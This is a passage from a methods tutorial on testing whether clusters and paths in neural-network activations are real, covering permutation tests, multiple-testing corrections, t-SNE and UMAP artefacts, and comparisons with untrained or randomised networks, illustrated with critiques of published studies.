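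SigClust needs only the variances along the 2,880 principal directions, so it may be the easiest of these methods to try. Each text, or each word if the claim is about words, should still contribute only one activation or average. If the researcher reduces the number of dimensions before clustering, they should apply the same reduction to the simulated data.

### Few points in many dimensions

With many dimensions and few inputs, any labels can seem to match the geometry. For example, if three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however we colour them. With four points at the corners of a square, this fails for 2 of the 16 possible colourings, those in which diagonally opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ.

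A flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 points in d dimensions, unless the points line up in some special way. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that it can still separate half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points. Activations in gpt-oss-20b have 2,880 dimensions, so a flat boundary could separate any 2,881 of them into "true" and "false", even if the researcher assigned those labels by flipping a coin.

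The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so by the same formula, a flat boundary could perfectly separate almost every possible labelling of 1,228 words, the number in Smigaj's study. This doesn't affect Smigaj's chi-squared test, which uses clusters formed without the labels. But if someone trained a classifier on those words and it separated nouns from verbs perfectly, we would learn almost nothing until they tested it on other words.

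Random labels can also produce an apparent wide gap between groups. Suppose a researcher draws 100 random points in 2,880 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, and randomly splits them into two groups of 50. If the researcher projects the points onto the line through the two group means, the groups appear as two narrow peaks about 10.7 standard deviations apart. This happens because each point pulls its own group's mean slightly towards itself, and these small pulls add up across 2,880 dimensions.

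New points would show no such gap, because they didn't contribute to the means. Collecting more points would also shrink the gap. With 10,000 points, the peaks would be only about 1.1 standard deviations apart and would overlap almost completely.

K-means has the same difficulty. In this example, each of the 100 points would be about 53.1 from its own group's mean and 54.2 from the other group's. If k-means started from this random division, it would stop immediately, because every point would already be closest to its own group's mean. The same is true of almost any other even division, so the result could depend entirely on the starting division.

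Real activations are usually less extreme because their dimensions are correlated. If nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 20 directions, the peaks for 100 points would be only about 0.9 standard deviations apart. Researchers should therefore check how many directions account for most of the variance, not just how many numbers the layer produces.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots can mislead

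Papers often illustrate clusters with a two-dimensional plot from t-SNE or UMAP. Such a plot can't preserve all the distances between points in thousands of dimensions, so both methods are designed mainly to keep points that are neighbours in the original space close together.

For each point, t-SNE converts the distances to the other points into probabilities that they are its neighbours. It adjusts the scale around each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. Then it arranges the points on the page to reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible.

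Even in random data, some points are closer together than others by chance. If the perplexity is low, t-SNE concentrates on these few neighbours and can pull them into tight, separate clumps. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson plotted 500 random points from a single normal distribution in 100 dimensions. With a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to show dramatic clusters.

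UMAP first connects each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours. It measures the distances to these neighbours relative to the distance to the closest one, so a point in a sparse region can have connections as strong as those of a point in a dense region. Another setting controls how tightly points can pack together in the plot. Clumps in the plot may therefore look equally dense when the original groups are not, and the gaps between clumps are not a reliable measure of how far apart the original groups are.

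These plots are useful for finding patterns to investigate, but running k-means or HDBSCAN on the plotted coordinates can label accidental clumps as clusters. A researcher who sees groups in a plot should look for them in the original activations, and should also simulate points from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations and plot them with the same settings. If the simulated points form similar clumps, the original plot is not evidence of separate groups.

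## How can shuffling show what chance alone produces?

Simulated data show what k-means finds when there are no groups. To learn how well clusters match labels by chance, a researcher can keep the real activations and shuffle the labels instead. This is how researchers simulate p-values for contingency tables that are too large for Fisher's exact test. The general method, called a permutation test, also works for other statistics, including those whose distribution nobody has worked out. It has four steps:

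1. Calculate a statistic, such as χ², purity or a classifier's accuracy, with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs. Each label stays as common as before, but any remaining connection with the activations is due to chance.
3. Repeat every part of the analysis that used the labels, and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the shuffled labels do at least as well as the real ones.

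Researchers most often go wrong in step 3. K-means doesn't use the labels, so the clusters can stay the same after each shuffle. But if the researcher tried every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and kept the one that best matched the labels, they have to repeat that search after each shuffle. Otherwise the real labels get nine chances to match and the shuffled labels get only one.

The shuffled items also have to be independent, so tokens from one response should keep the same label. The items can be parts of the model instead of inputs. For example, a researcher could compare a grouping of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) with random groupings of the same sizes.

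### The smallest possible p-value

If b of the m shuffles give a result at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The extra 1s count the real labelling. If labels and activations are unrelated, the real labelling is just another random labelling, and its result is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 results. With ten shuffles, it has a 1 in 11 chance of ranking first, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.09, however strong the result. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and 0.001 takes at least 999.

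*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) points out that many programs report b/m instead. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, both b = 0 and b = 1 would count as significant, so the false-positive rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%. The error matters most in studies that run many tests. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for the number of tests.

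*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, mainly that no shuffle repeats another or the real labelling. Most programs allow repeats, which makes the p-value slightly too large. For two groups of five inputs and 100 shuffles, none of which matches the real result, the formula gives 0.0099, while Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact value of 0.0080.

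### Why random labels can score above 50%

In *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, Salvi and Wolfson (2026) tested whether a computer's processor behaves differently when a language model reads emotional rather than neutral text. They gave Meta's Llama-3.1 70B 20 prompts about crises, such as a car crash, and 20 dry passages on subjects such as geology. They ran each prompt eight times, for 320 trials in total. In each trial, they recorded how much the processor throttled, or slowed itself down to limit heat and power use. They summarised each recording with five features, such as its slope, and used k-means to divide the trials into two clusters on each feature. These recordings aren't activations, but clusters of activations can be compared with labels in the same way.

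The slope gave the best match, placing 60.9% of trials in the cluster that matched their label. Salvi and Wolfson describe the chance level as exactly 50%. They ran a null test in which they clustered only the emotional or only the neutral trials and randomly assigned each label to half of them. The average match in this test was 53.1%.

The extra 3% comes from how the clusters were matched to labels. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so each cluster was given the label that most of its members had. If random labels match the clusters in 47% of trials, swapping the clusters' names raises the match to 53%. The match therefore cannot fall below 50%, so its average over random labels must be above 50%.

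We can calculate how far above 50% the match should be by chance. Each null test used 160 trials (20 prompts × 8 runs). If the two clusters are about equal in size, the number of matches before any swap averages 80, with a standard deviation of √160/2 ≈ 6.3. In a normal distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, which here is about 5 trials, or 3.2% of 160. The expected match is therefore 53.2%, close to the reported 53.1%.

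For n inputs, the chance level is roughly 0.5 + 0.4/√n. It is 52.2% for the 320 trials in the real comparison, so the null test slightly overstated the chance level there. For twelve words in two equal clusters, it is 61%, as high as Salvi and Wolfson's best result.

Salvi and Wolfson used a null test with random labels and concluded that their result for a smaller model, Llama-2 7B, was indistinguishable from chance. The real labels matched the clusters in 54.4% of trials, while random labels gave 52.8% and 53.6%. The null test was useful because 54.4% might look like a weak effect when compared only with a chance level of 50%.

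Other chance levels are just as easy to get wrong. For example, if a researcher takes ten unrelated activations and subtracts their average from each, their average pairwise similarity will be about −0.11, not 0. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels includes such effects in the baseline, even if the researcher hasn't noticed them.

### Do repeated runs weaken the result?

Each prompt ran eight times, and runs of the same prompt may resemble each other, so the 320 trials may not be independent. If they were, a match of 60.9% would give χ² ≈ 15.3 and a p-value of about 0.0001. The null test couldn't detect dependence between runs because it assigned random labels to single trials instead of whole prompts. Dividing χ² by the design effect, 1 + 7ρ, shows how much ρ, the correlation between runs of the same prompt, could matter.

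| Correlation ρ | Corrected χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.17 |

Another of Salvi and Wolfson's checks suggests that the correlation is small. They repeated the clustering on random subsets of 11 to 20 prompts per condition, and the standard deviation of the match never exceeded 0.019. If the trials were independent, we would expect a standard deviation of about 0.025 for the smallest subsets. If ρ were 0.5, we would expect about 0.052, because the match would depend heavily on which prompts were in the subset.

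The trials could also depend on each other because each run processed the 20 prompts of one condition in a row, and the machine restarted before the other 20. If the machine's state differed between these two blocks, the study has only eight independent comparisons, one per run. The slope differed in the same direction in seven of the eight runs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time. The variance differed in the same direction in all eight, which would occur by chance 0.8% of the time.

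So the processor probably did respond differently to these two sets of prompts, but the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 suggests. Shuffling also can't show that emotion caused the difference. As Salvi and Wolfson acknowledge, the emotional prompts also had a more varied vocabulary and differed in grammar and narrative style. Testing emotion separately would require prompts that match in these ways.

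### Why inputs share paths

A path is harder to test than a single set of clusters, because an input's clusters at neighbouring layers are usually related. If every layer of a transformer added an unrelated update of the same size to the residual stream, the vector after layer 12 would still share eleven of its twelve updates with the vector after layer 11. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, would be √(11/12) ≈ 0.96.

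Measurements on real models show a similar pattern. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports similarities above 95% between some neighbouring later layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that most layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B change the residual stream much less than those in the first half.

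In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) combine the similarities between all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth, much as an effective sample size does for correlated observations. It equals the number of layers, L, if the layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are identical. Unrelated updates of equal size would give 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, they measured effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30. They warn that a low value doesn't mean the model makes no use of its layers.

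Similarity between adjacent layers has a large effect on paths. Suppose 12 layers have two equal clusters each, and an input stays in the corresponding cluster from one layer to the next 90% of the time. About 31% of inputs would stay in corresponding clusters through all 12 layers, compared with 0.05% if the layers were independent. Two randomly chosen inputs would share a complete path about 230 times as often as they would with independent layers.

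### Three baselines for paths

A researcher can shuffle paths in several ways, each of which tests a different claim.

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays the same | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters, separately in each layer | Cluster sizes | Clusters in different layers are related |
| The rest of the path, among inputs in the same cluster | Cluster sizes and transitions between neighbouring layers | The earlier path matters, even when we know the current cluster |
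| Labels | All paths | Paths match the labels |

In Kroeger and Bindschaedler's network for cats and dogs, nearly all of the images followed the same three paths. If we shuffled the images' cluster assignments separately in each layer, only about 13% of the images would follow those paths, so the clusters in different layers are very strongly related. But we would expect this in almost any network, because each layer computes its output from the one before.

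For their vision transformer, they conclude that representations concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, because the images followed only 28,712 of 800,000. Under the same baseline, with equal cluster sizes and independent layers, their 150,000 images would have followed only about 137,000 paths. The observed number is about a fifth of that, so the concentration is real but much less striking than 28,712 of 800,000 suggests. The difference would be smaller still if the baseline used unequal clusters or kept the similarity between layers.

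A stricter test preserves the transitions between layers. For each cluster in a middle layer, the researcher shuffles the remaining parts of the paths among the inputs in that cluster, so an input's next cluster depends only on its current one. For the cats and dogs, this would reproduce the three paths exactly, so the complete paths contain no pattern beyond these single steps. For example, every image in cluster 0 of the first layer went on to cluster 1 of the second, so shuffling within that cluster changes nothing.

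*HYPA* (LaRock, Nanumyan and colleagues, 2019) uses the same idea to find unusual routes through networks, such as air passengers' journeys. In one example, 235 paths all pass through the same middle point, X.

| Path | Observed | Expected from single steps |
|---|---|---|
| A→X→C | 30 | 17.2 |
| A→X→D | 0 | 12.8 |
| B→X→C | 105 | 117.8 |
| B→X→D | 100 | 87.2 |

The most common path, B→X→C, occurs less often than expected, while A→X→C, the rarest path that occurs at all, occurs more often. A researcher who interpreted only the most frequent paths would miss this. The table is a contingency table of earlier against later positions, and χ² is about 25 with 1 degree of freedom. For longer paths, LaRock and colleagues calculate the expected counts from all the shorter paths, so that an unusual short path doesn't make every longer path containing it look unusual.

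However, rejecting this baseline doesn't prove that a network has distinct routes. Suppose each input has a single normally distributed value at each layer, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers. Each value depends only on the previous one, and there are no groups, but k-means splits the values in half at every layer. Among inputs in the upper half at layer 2, 88% of those that were also there at layer 1 stay there at layer 3, compared with 69% of those that came from the lower half. Inputs that have just crossed the boundary tend to be closer to it, so they are more likely to cross back.

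With 1,000 inputs, a test would nearly always detect this difference. The earlier cluster helps predict the later one only because the current cluster doesn't record how close the input is to the boundary. To rule out this explanation, the researcher can simulate normally distributed activations with the same covariances within and between layers, cluster them the same way, and see whether the simulated paths show the same pattern.

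Shuffling the labels doesn't change the paths, so the similarity between layers can't produce a false match with the labels. In the table of cats and dogs, V would typically be about 0.01 with shuffled labels, compared with the real 0.94. To test whether the full paths match the labels better than the last cluster alone, the researcher should shuffle labels only among inputs with the same last cluster. For the cats and dogs, the p-value would be 1 because the last cluster determines the whole path.

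None of these methods changes the network itself, so they can't show whether training produced the paths.

### Searching over layers, cluster counts and labels

Researchers rarely test just one set of clusters. Suppose a study clusters 12 layers, tries five different numbers of clusters in each, and compares the results with four sets of labels. This makes 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 tests. Even if the clusters and labels are unrelated, an average of 12 tests will be significant at the 5% level.

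False positives also tend to occur in neighbouring layers, because those layers contain similar information. One study might find none and another might find 30, most of them in consecutive layers. The same accidental match would have carried over from one layer to the next, but each layer's result could be mistaken for independent evidence.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/240 ≈ 0.0002. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%, regardless of how the tests are related. But a permutation test then needs at least 4,799 shuffles to reach significance. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which becomes 0.24 after correction.

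Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of significant results that are false positives. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is its rank × 0.05 / the number of tests. They find the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold and count it and all smaller ones as significant. The table shows an example with five tests.

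| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

One result passes the Bonferroni correction and three pass Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a study meant to produce a list of layers to investigate further, where a few errors are tolerable. It is less suitable for a study that will report only its strongest match, because that match could be one of the errors. Its guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

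A permutation test based on the maximum statistic is usually the best way to test the strongest match. After each shuffle, the researcher repeats all 240 tests and records only the strongest result, then compares the strongest real result with these maximums to get a p-value. Since this is a single comparison, 999 shuffles are enough to reach 0.001. The clusters don't depend on the labels, so the researcher needs to run k-means only 60 times, once for each combination of layer and number of clusters. Each shuffle should move all four labels of an input together to preserve any relationship between them.

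The maximum-statistic test adjusts automatically for similar layers. If all 12 layers gave identical clusters, the study would contain only 20 different tests. The Bonferroni threshold would still be p < 0.0002, while the maximum-statistic threshold would be about 0.0025, or higher if those 20 tests were also related.

But the 240 results have to be on a comparable scale. With 1,000 inputs and two labels, V is typically about 0.03 by chance for two clusters and 0.09 for ten, so the largest V would usually come from the tests with the most clusters. Using the smallest chi-squared p-value as the statistic largely avoids this problem. It doesn't matter much if those p-values are inaccurate, because the researcher calculates them the same way for the real and the shuffled labels.

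All of these corrections have to count every test that could have produced the reported result. Salvi and Wolfson multiplied their p-values by four, the number of features that had passed a filter. The filter kept features that differed in the same direction in at least six of the eight runs, and a feature unrelated to the prompts would pass about 29% of the time. Because the filter used the same data as the tests, they should have multiplied by at least five, the number of features before filtering.

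They also recorded at least two other active hardware signals, which showed no effect, and focused on the one that did. Three signals with five features each would make 15 tests. Multiplying by 15 to correct for this would raise the weakest of their four significant p-values from 0.001 to about 0.005, so the differences between the two sets of prompts are a bigger problem for their result than the number of tests.

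## Would an untrained network show the same clusters?

Shuffling labels or paths leaves the network unchanged, so it can't show whether training produced the clusters. A real pattern can come from structure already in the inputs rather than from learning. For example, Chen and Witten found clearly different clusters in the raw pixels of mixed MNIST digits. An untrained network that passed those pixels on with little change would show similar clusters.

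Structure in text can produce clusters even in an untrained network. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 tokens through a transformer with random weights, using five nouns and five verbs that appear 100 times each. Every occurrence of a word starts from the same vector, so that word's activations resemble each other. If k-means with ten clusters gives each word its own cluster, the clusters predict word class perfectly. A test of association between cluster and word class gives χ² = 1,000 and Cramér's V = 1, although the network has learned nothing about grammar.

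The architecture also adds structure. Attention heads update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. In an untrained network the weights are often nearly equal, so many tokens receive almost the same update. Suppose the tokens' vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the network adds the same vector to each, with length 3 and at right angles to them all, the cosine similarity between any two tokens rises from 0 to 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

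A researcher can find out how much of a pattern comes from such causes by repeating the whole analysis on a network without the learned structure. There are several ways to build one, and they can lead to different results.

### Shuffling a network's weights

An early version of this test grouped neurons rather than inputs. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) looked for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. The strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight, the number that multiplies one neuron's output before it reaches the next neuron.

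The researchers trained small networks to classify images and then pruned them, which means setting most of the weights (here 90%) to zero. They divided the neurons into four groups and measured the separation with the n-cut:

n-cut = Σ (weight of connections leaving the group / weight of all connections of its neurons)

The n-cut is a sum over the four groups, so a value of 2 means that, on average, half of a group's connection weight leads outside it. Lower values mean better separation.

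A network with a few large weights and many zeros is easier to divide into clusters than one with similar weights everywhere, regardless of what it has learned. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered the shuffled networks too. A network with a lower n-cut than all its shuffles has a p-value of 1/321, or about 0.003. They trained ten networks for each row of the table, and half of the rows used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

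| Images | Dropout | Networks below all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

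The effects are small even where they are consistent. In the Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout, 47% of a group's connection weight led outside it, compared with 50% after shuffling. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout had a higher n-cut than all of their shuffles. Dividing the networks into seven or ten groups gave results similar to dividing them into four, but dividing them into two did not.

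The choice of control also changes the conclusion. Randomly initialised networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, so every average in the table would look low by comparison. But the researchers also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. These networks classified the images no better than chance, yet pruning lowered their average n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09. Shuffled versions of these pruned networks averaged 2.08. If the researchers had compared them only with untrained networks, the drop would have looked like a result of learning, when it came from the zeros that pruning introduced.

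When the random dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffle. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST. Groups of neurons can therefore form as a network learns arbitrary labels, so finding them in a clothing classifier doesn't show that they correspond to sleeves or collars.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the earlier paper, distinguishes absolute clusterability, the n-cut itself, from relative clusterability, the n-cut compared with shuffles. Filan, Casper and colleagues used 12 groups and 50 shuffles. Small convolutional networks were usually more clusterable than at initialisation, but pruning did not make them more clusterable relative to their shuffles. Several large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of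 photographs, were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

They also tested a case in which they expected to find groups. Some networks were trained to add two digits shown side by side, a task that lets different neurons process each half of the image. Others were trained to name the digit shown in two images of the same digit. The networks that added digits were more clusterable relative to their shuffles, though not in absolute terms. Such a test helps show that a method can detect structure when there is a reason for it to exist.

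Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups matter more than arbitrary ones by comparing each group with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. More often than chance would predict, removing a group hurt performance more than removing any of its random counterparts, but the groups were not always more important on average. For example, four of ten groups might matter more than all their counterparts while the other six matter less than most of theirs. The neurons in a group also tended to respond to the same features of the input, though not to the same image class. Both comparisons were made within trained networks, so they don't test the effect of training.

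### Interpretable features in random transformers

A more recent example is the automated score that researchers often use to judge the features of sparse autoencoders. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. It is then given passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to decide whether the feature is active on those tokens.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to several Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings.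 They also used the models as they were before training.

Randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest model their scores overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, so that even two occurrences of "time" had unrelated vectors.

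The reason may be that random layers preserve the structure of their inputs. Suppose each input x is a combination of a few features from a long list:

x = Dz

Here the columns of D are the features' directions, and z contains mostly zeros. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active, and a sparse autoencoder can look for them in the new directions. Heap and colleagues also passed structureless random inputs through small untrained networks and found that the outputs were fairly easy to describe with few features. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

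The features did differ between trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it tended to stay low, because features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the latest version of the paper, they conclude that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found anything extra in trained models, but they explicitly do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra.

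Researchers can also randomise the method instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. In one baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
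|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, learning can still considerably change a direction that remains partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any useful direction perpendicular to that start. Among 73,728 completely random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of one of the models tested, the closest to a given target would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 to it. The scores may therefore depend more on learning than the name "frozen" suggests.

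Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data doesn't have this problem, because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

The equivalent check for clusters would be to replace the k-means centres with randomly chosen activations and assign every input to the nearest one. If the resulting groups match the labels just as well, the match doesn't depend on the particular clusters k-means found.

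### Do untrained networks cluster more?

*Part 1* of a 2026 LessWrong series on token clusters reports that untrained networks pulled tokens together faster than trained ones, although the previous examples might suggest that training adds structure. The post's main measure is the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
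| ALBERT-base, 12 layers | Trained | About 0 |
| ALBERT-base | Untrained | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
| GPT-2 Large and XL | Trained | About 0.01 to 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Large | Untrained | About 0.75 |
| GPT-2 Small | Trained | About 0.87 to 0.97 |

The experiments build on a mathematical result that attention in simplified transformers eventually draws all tokens to a single point. The post concludes that the architecture produces clusters by default and that training counteracts a complete collapse.

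This measure doesn't distinguish separate groups from one large clump, though. If 100 tokens form two tight groups of 50, 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs, or 49%, have a similarity above 0.9. The post gives zero for this case, which overlooks the pairs within each group. With ten tight groups of ten, the share is 9%. A share of 75% could come from a single group containing about 87% of the tokens, or from a large vector that most tokens share. The untrained GPT-2 Large therefore seems to have collapsed further, and the low figures for the trained models are compatible with many small groups. Subtracting the average activation before measuring similarity would help separate the two cases.

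The conclusion about training also rests on few comparisons. Only ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large had untrained counterparts. Tokens were more similar to each other in trained GPT-2 Small than in untrained GPT-2 Large, but without an untrained version of GPT-2 Small, we can't tell whether training increased or reduced the similarity in that model. The post describes one set of random weights for each comparison. If we treat the untrained network as a random draw, a single draw can't give a p-value below 1/2, however many prompts the researcher runs.

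### Testing against one hundred untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers can run a complete analysis on a network that contains no relevant mechanism and still get a plausible explanation. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the simplest of these false findings. In other cases, the effect is much too large to be a fluke, but a random network produces one just as large.

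The paper proposes a permutation test that uses untrained networks in place of shuffled data. The researcher reinitialises the network many times, repeats the analysis on each copy, and counts how often a copy does at least as well as the trained network. The paper tries this with linear classifiers, using 100 random copies of each model.

In the first experiment, the classifiers predicted from BERT's average activation whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. This can happen because a random network still gives "terrible" its own vector, so the average activation contains information about which words are in the sentence. A classifier can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews, whether or not the network represents sentiment.

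In the second, the classifiers predicted each token's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and their margin over the copies was much smaller than their margin over guessing. The paper doesn't conclude that the other layers lack grammatical information. Much of that information is available from the word's identity, and random layers preserve it.

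The third experiment used place names and a small Pythia model, and randomised every layer above the trained embeddings. A linear model fitted to the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. Because the embeddings were trained, this control tests what the later layers add. Even if they had added nothing, the model could still have learned geography in its embeddings.

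One hundred copies are enough for a single test, but a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers would take at least 239. Comparing the trained model's best layer with each copy's best layer would remove the need for the correction. The negative result for sentiment is also tentative, because the trained model's advantage over the copies grew in later layers and a larger sample might detect it.

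Comparing a trained network with untrained ones addresses only part of the paper's argument. The more basic problem it raises is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well, and this can happen even when a pattern appears only after training.

### When a control is too easy to beat

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* reports four effects: related prompts draw together in middle and late layers, reasoning prompts follow more sharply curved paths, the two meanings of an ambiguous word move apart, and the similarity between neighbouring layers goes through three phases. According to the abstract, all four vanish when the researchers shuffle the layers or use "random embeddings". Whether this is strong evidence of learning depends on what each control preserves.

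Shuffling the layers changes their order but keeps every activation. The convergence index at each layer is the average distance to prompts from other categories minus the average distance within the category, so it depends on that layer alone. In GPT-2 Small, a shuffle rearranges 13 values, so the highest value stays the same and only the steady rise disappears. Shuffling would remove almost any gradual change across layers, including one in an untrained network.

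The length of a path shows the same problem. Suppose 12 layers each add an unrelated update of length 1 to the residual stream. In the correct order, the path has length 12. After shuffling the positions, two successive ones may be many updates apart, and the average length rises to about 24.5. The correct order looks special even though every update was random.

The "random embeddings" control reinitialises the whole model, which makes it more demanding than its name suggests. Differences in curvature between types of prompt were below 0.05 radians in this untrained network, whereas in the trained GPT-2 reasoning prompts averaged 0.78 radians and simple rewordings 0.31, a difference of 0.47. The untrained network also lacked the three phases, and its neighbouring layers had a similarity above 0.92 throughout.

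This high similarity may mean that the untrained layers made small updates. Weights often grow during training, and the paper doesn't report matching the size of the untrained network's weights to the trained network's. Heap and colleagues found that trained models resembled randomised models with weights of the trained size more closely than they resembled models before training. A control with matched weights would show whether curvature depends only on what the network learned or also on the size of its updates. The paper also used a single random network, so it can't show how much untrained networks vary.

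For convergence, the paper reports results with shuffled labels and shuffled layers but gives no figures for the untrained network. Shuffling the labels reduced the peak in GPT-2 from 0.41 to 0.02, which shows that the categories are related to the activations, but not that training created the relationship. Prompts about animals may share words that prompts about vehicles lack, in which case averaging over tokens would bring the animal prompts closer together even with random weights.

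The result for ambiguous words needs the most caution. "Bank" starts from nearly the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", so the distance between the two is almost certain to grow in any network with attention. The paper's comparison with unambiguous words is a useful control, but it reports no measurements from an untrained network here either. The text gives a 5.6-fold increase for GPT-2, while the caption of the corresponding figure gives a 6.5-fold increase "in mock data", so it is unclear whether the figure shows measurements from real models.

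### Choosing a control

"Random embeddings" can mean reinitialising the whole model, giving each vocabulary entry a fixed random vector, or drawing a new vector every time a token appears. Only the last control removes the similarity between repeats of the same word, so it is the easiest for a trained network to beat. The table compares the main options.

| Control | What stays the same | What a difference from the trained network suggests |
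|---|---|---|
| Reinitialised weights | Architecture and inputs | Training matters, if only by changing the size of the weights |
| Random weights of the trained size | Also the mean and variance of each weight matrix | More than the overall size of the weights matters |
| Shuffled weights | Also the exact set of weights in each layer, including zeros | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Trained embeddings with random layers | What the model learned about separate tokens | The later layers add something |
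| Trained layers with new noise for each token | The learned layers, but no consistent inputs | The pattern depends on real inputs |

*The Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations as a control. This control is useful for claims about individual neurons but not for k-means, because a rotation preserves every distance. With the same starting centres, k-means would return the same clusters.

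To test whether training produced a set of clusters, random weights of the same size as the trained ones are a good default control. The researcher should cluster each random network afresh with the same settings. Shuffled weights are worth adding if the trained network has many zero weights or a few very large ones. Using several controls helps locate the cause of a pattern. For example, if the pattern disappears with random weights but remains with shuffled ones, the values of the weights may be enough to explain it, regardless of their arrangement.

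### What remains if the pattern appears without training?

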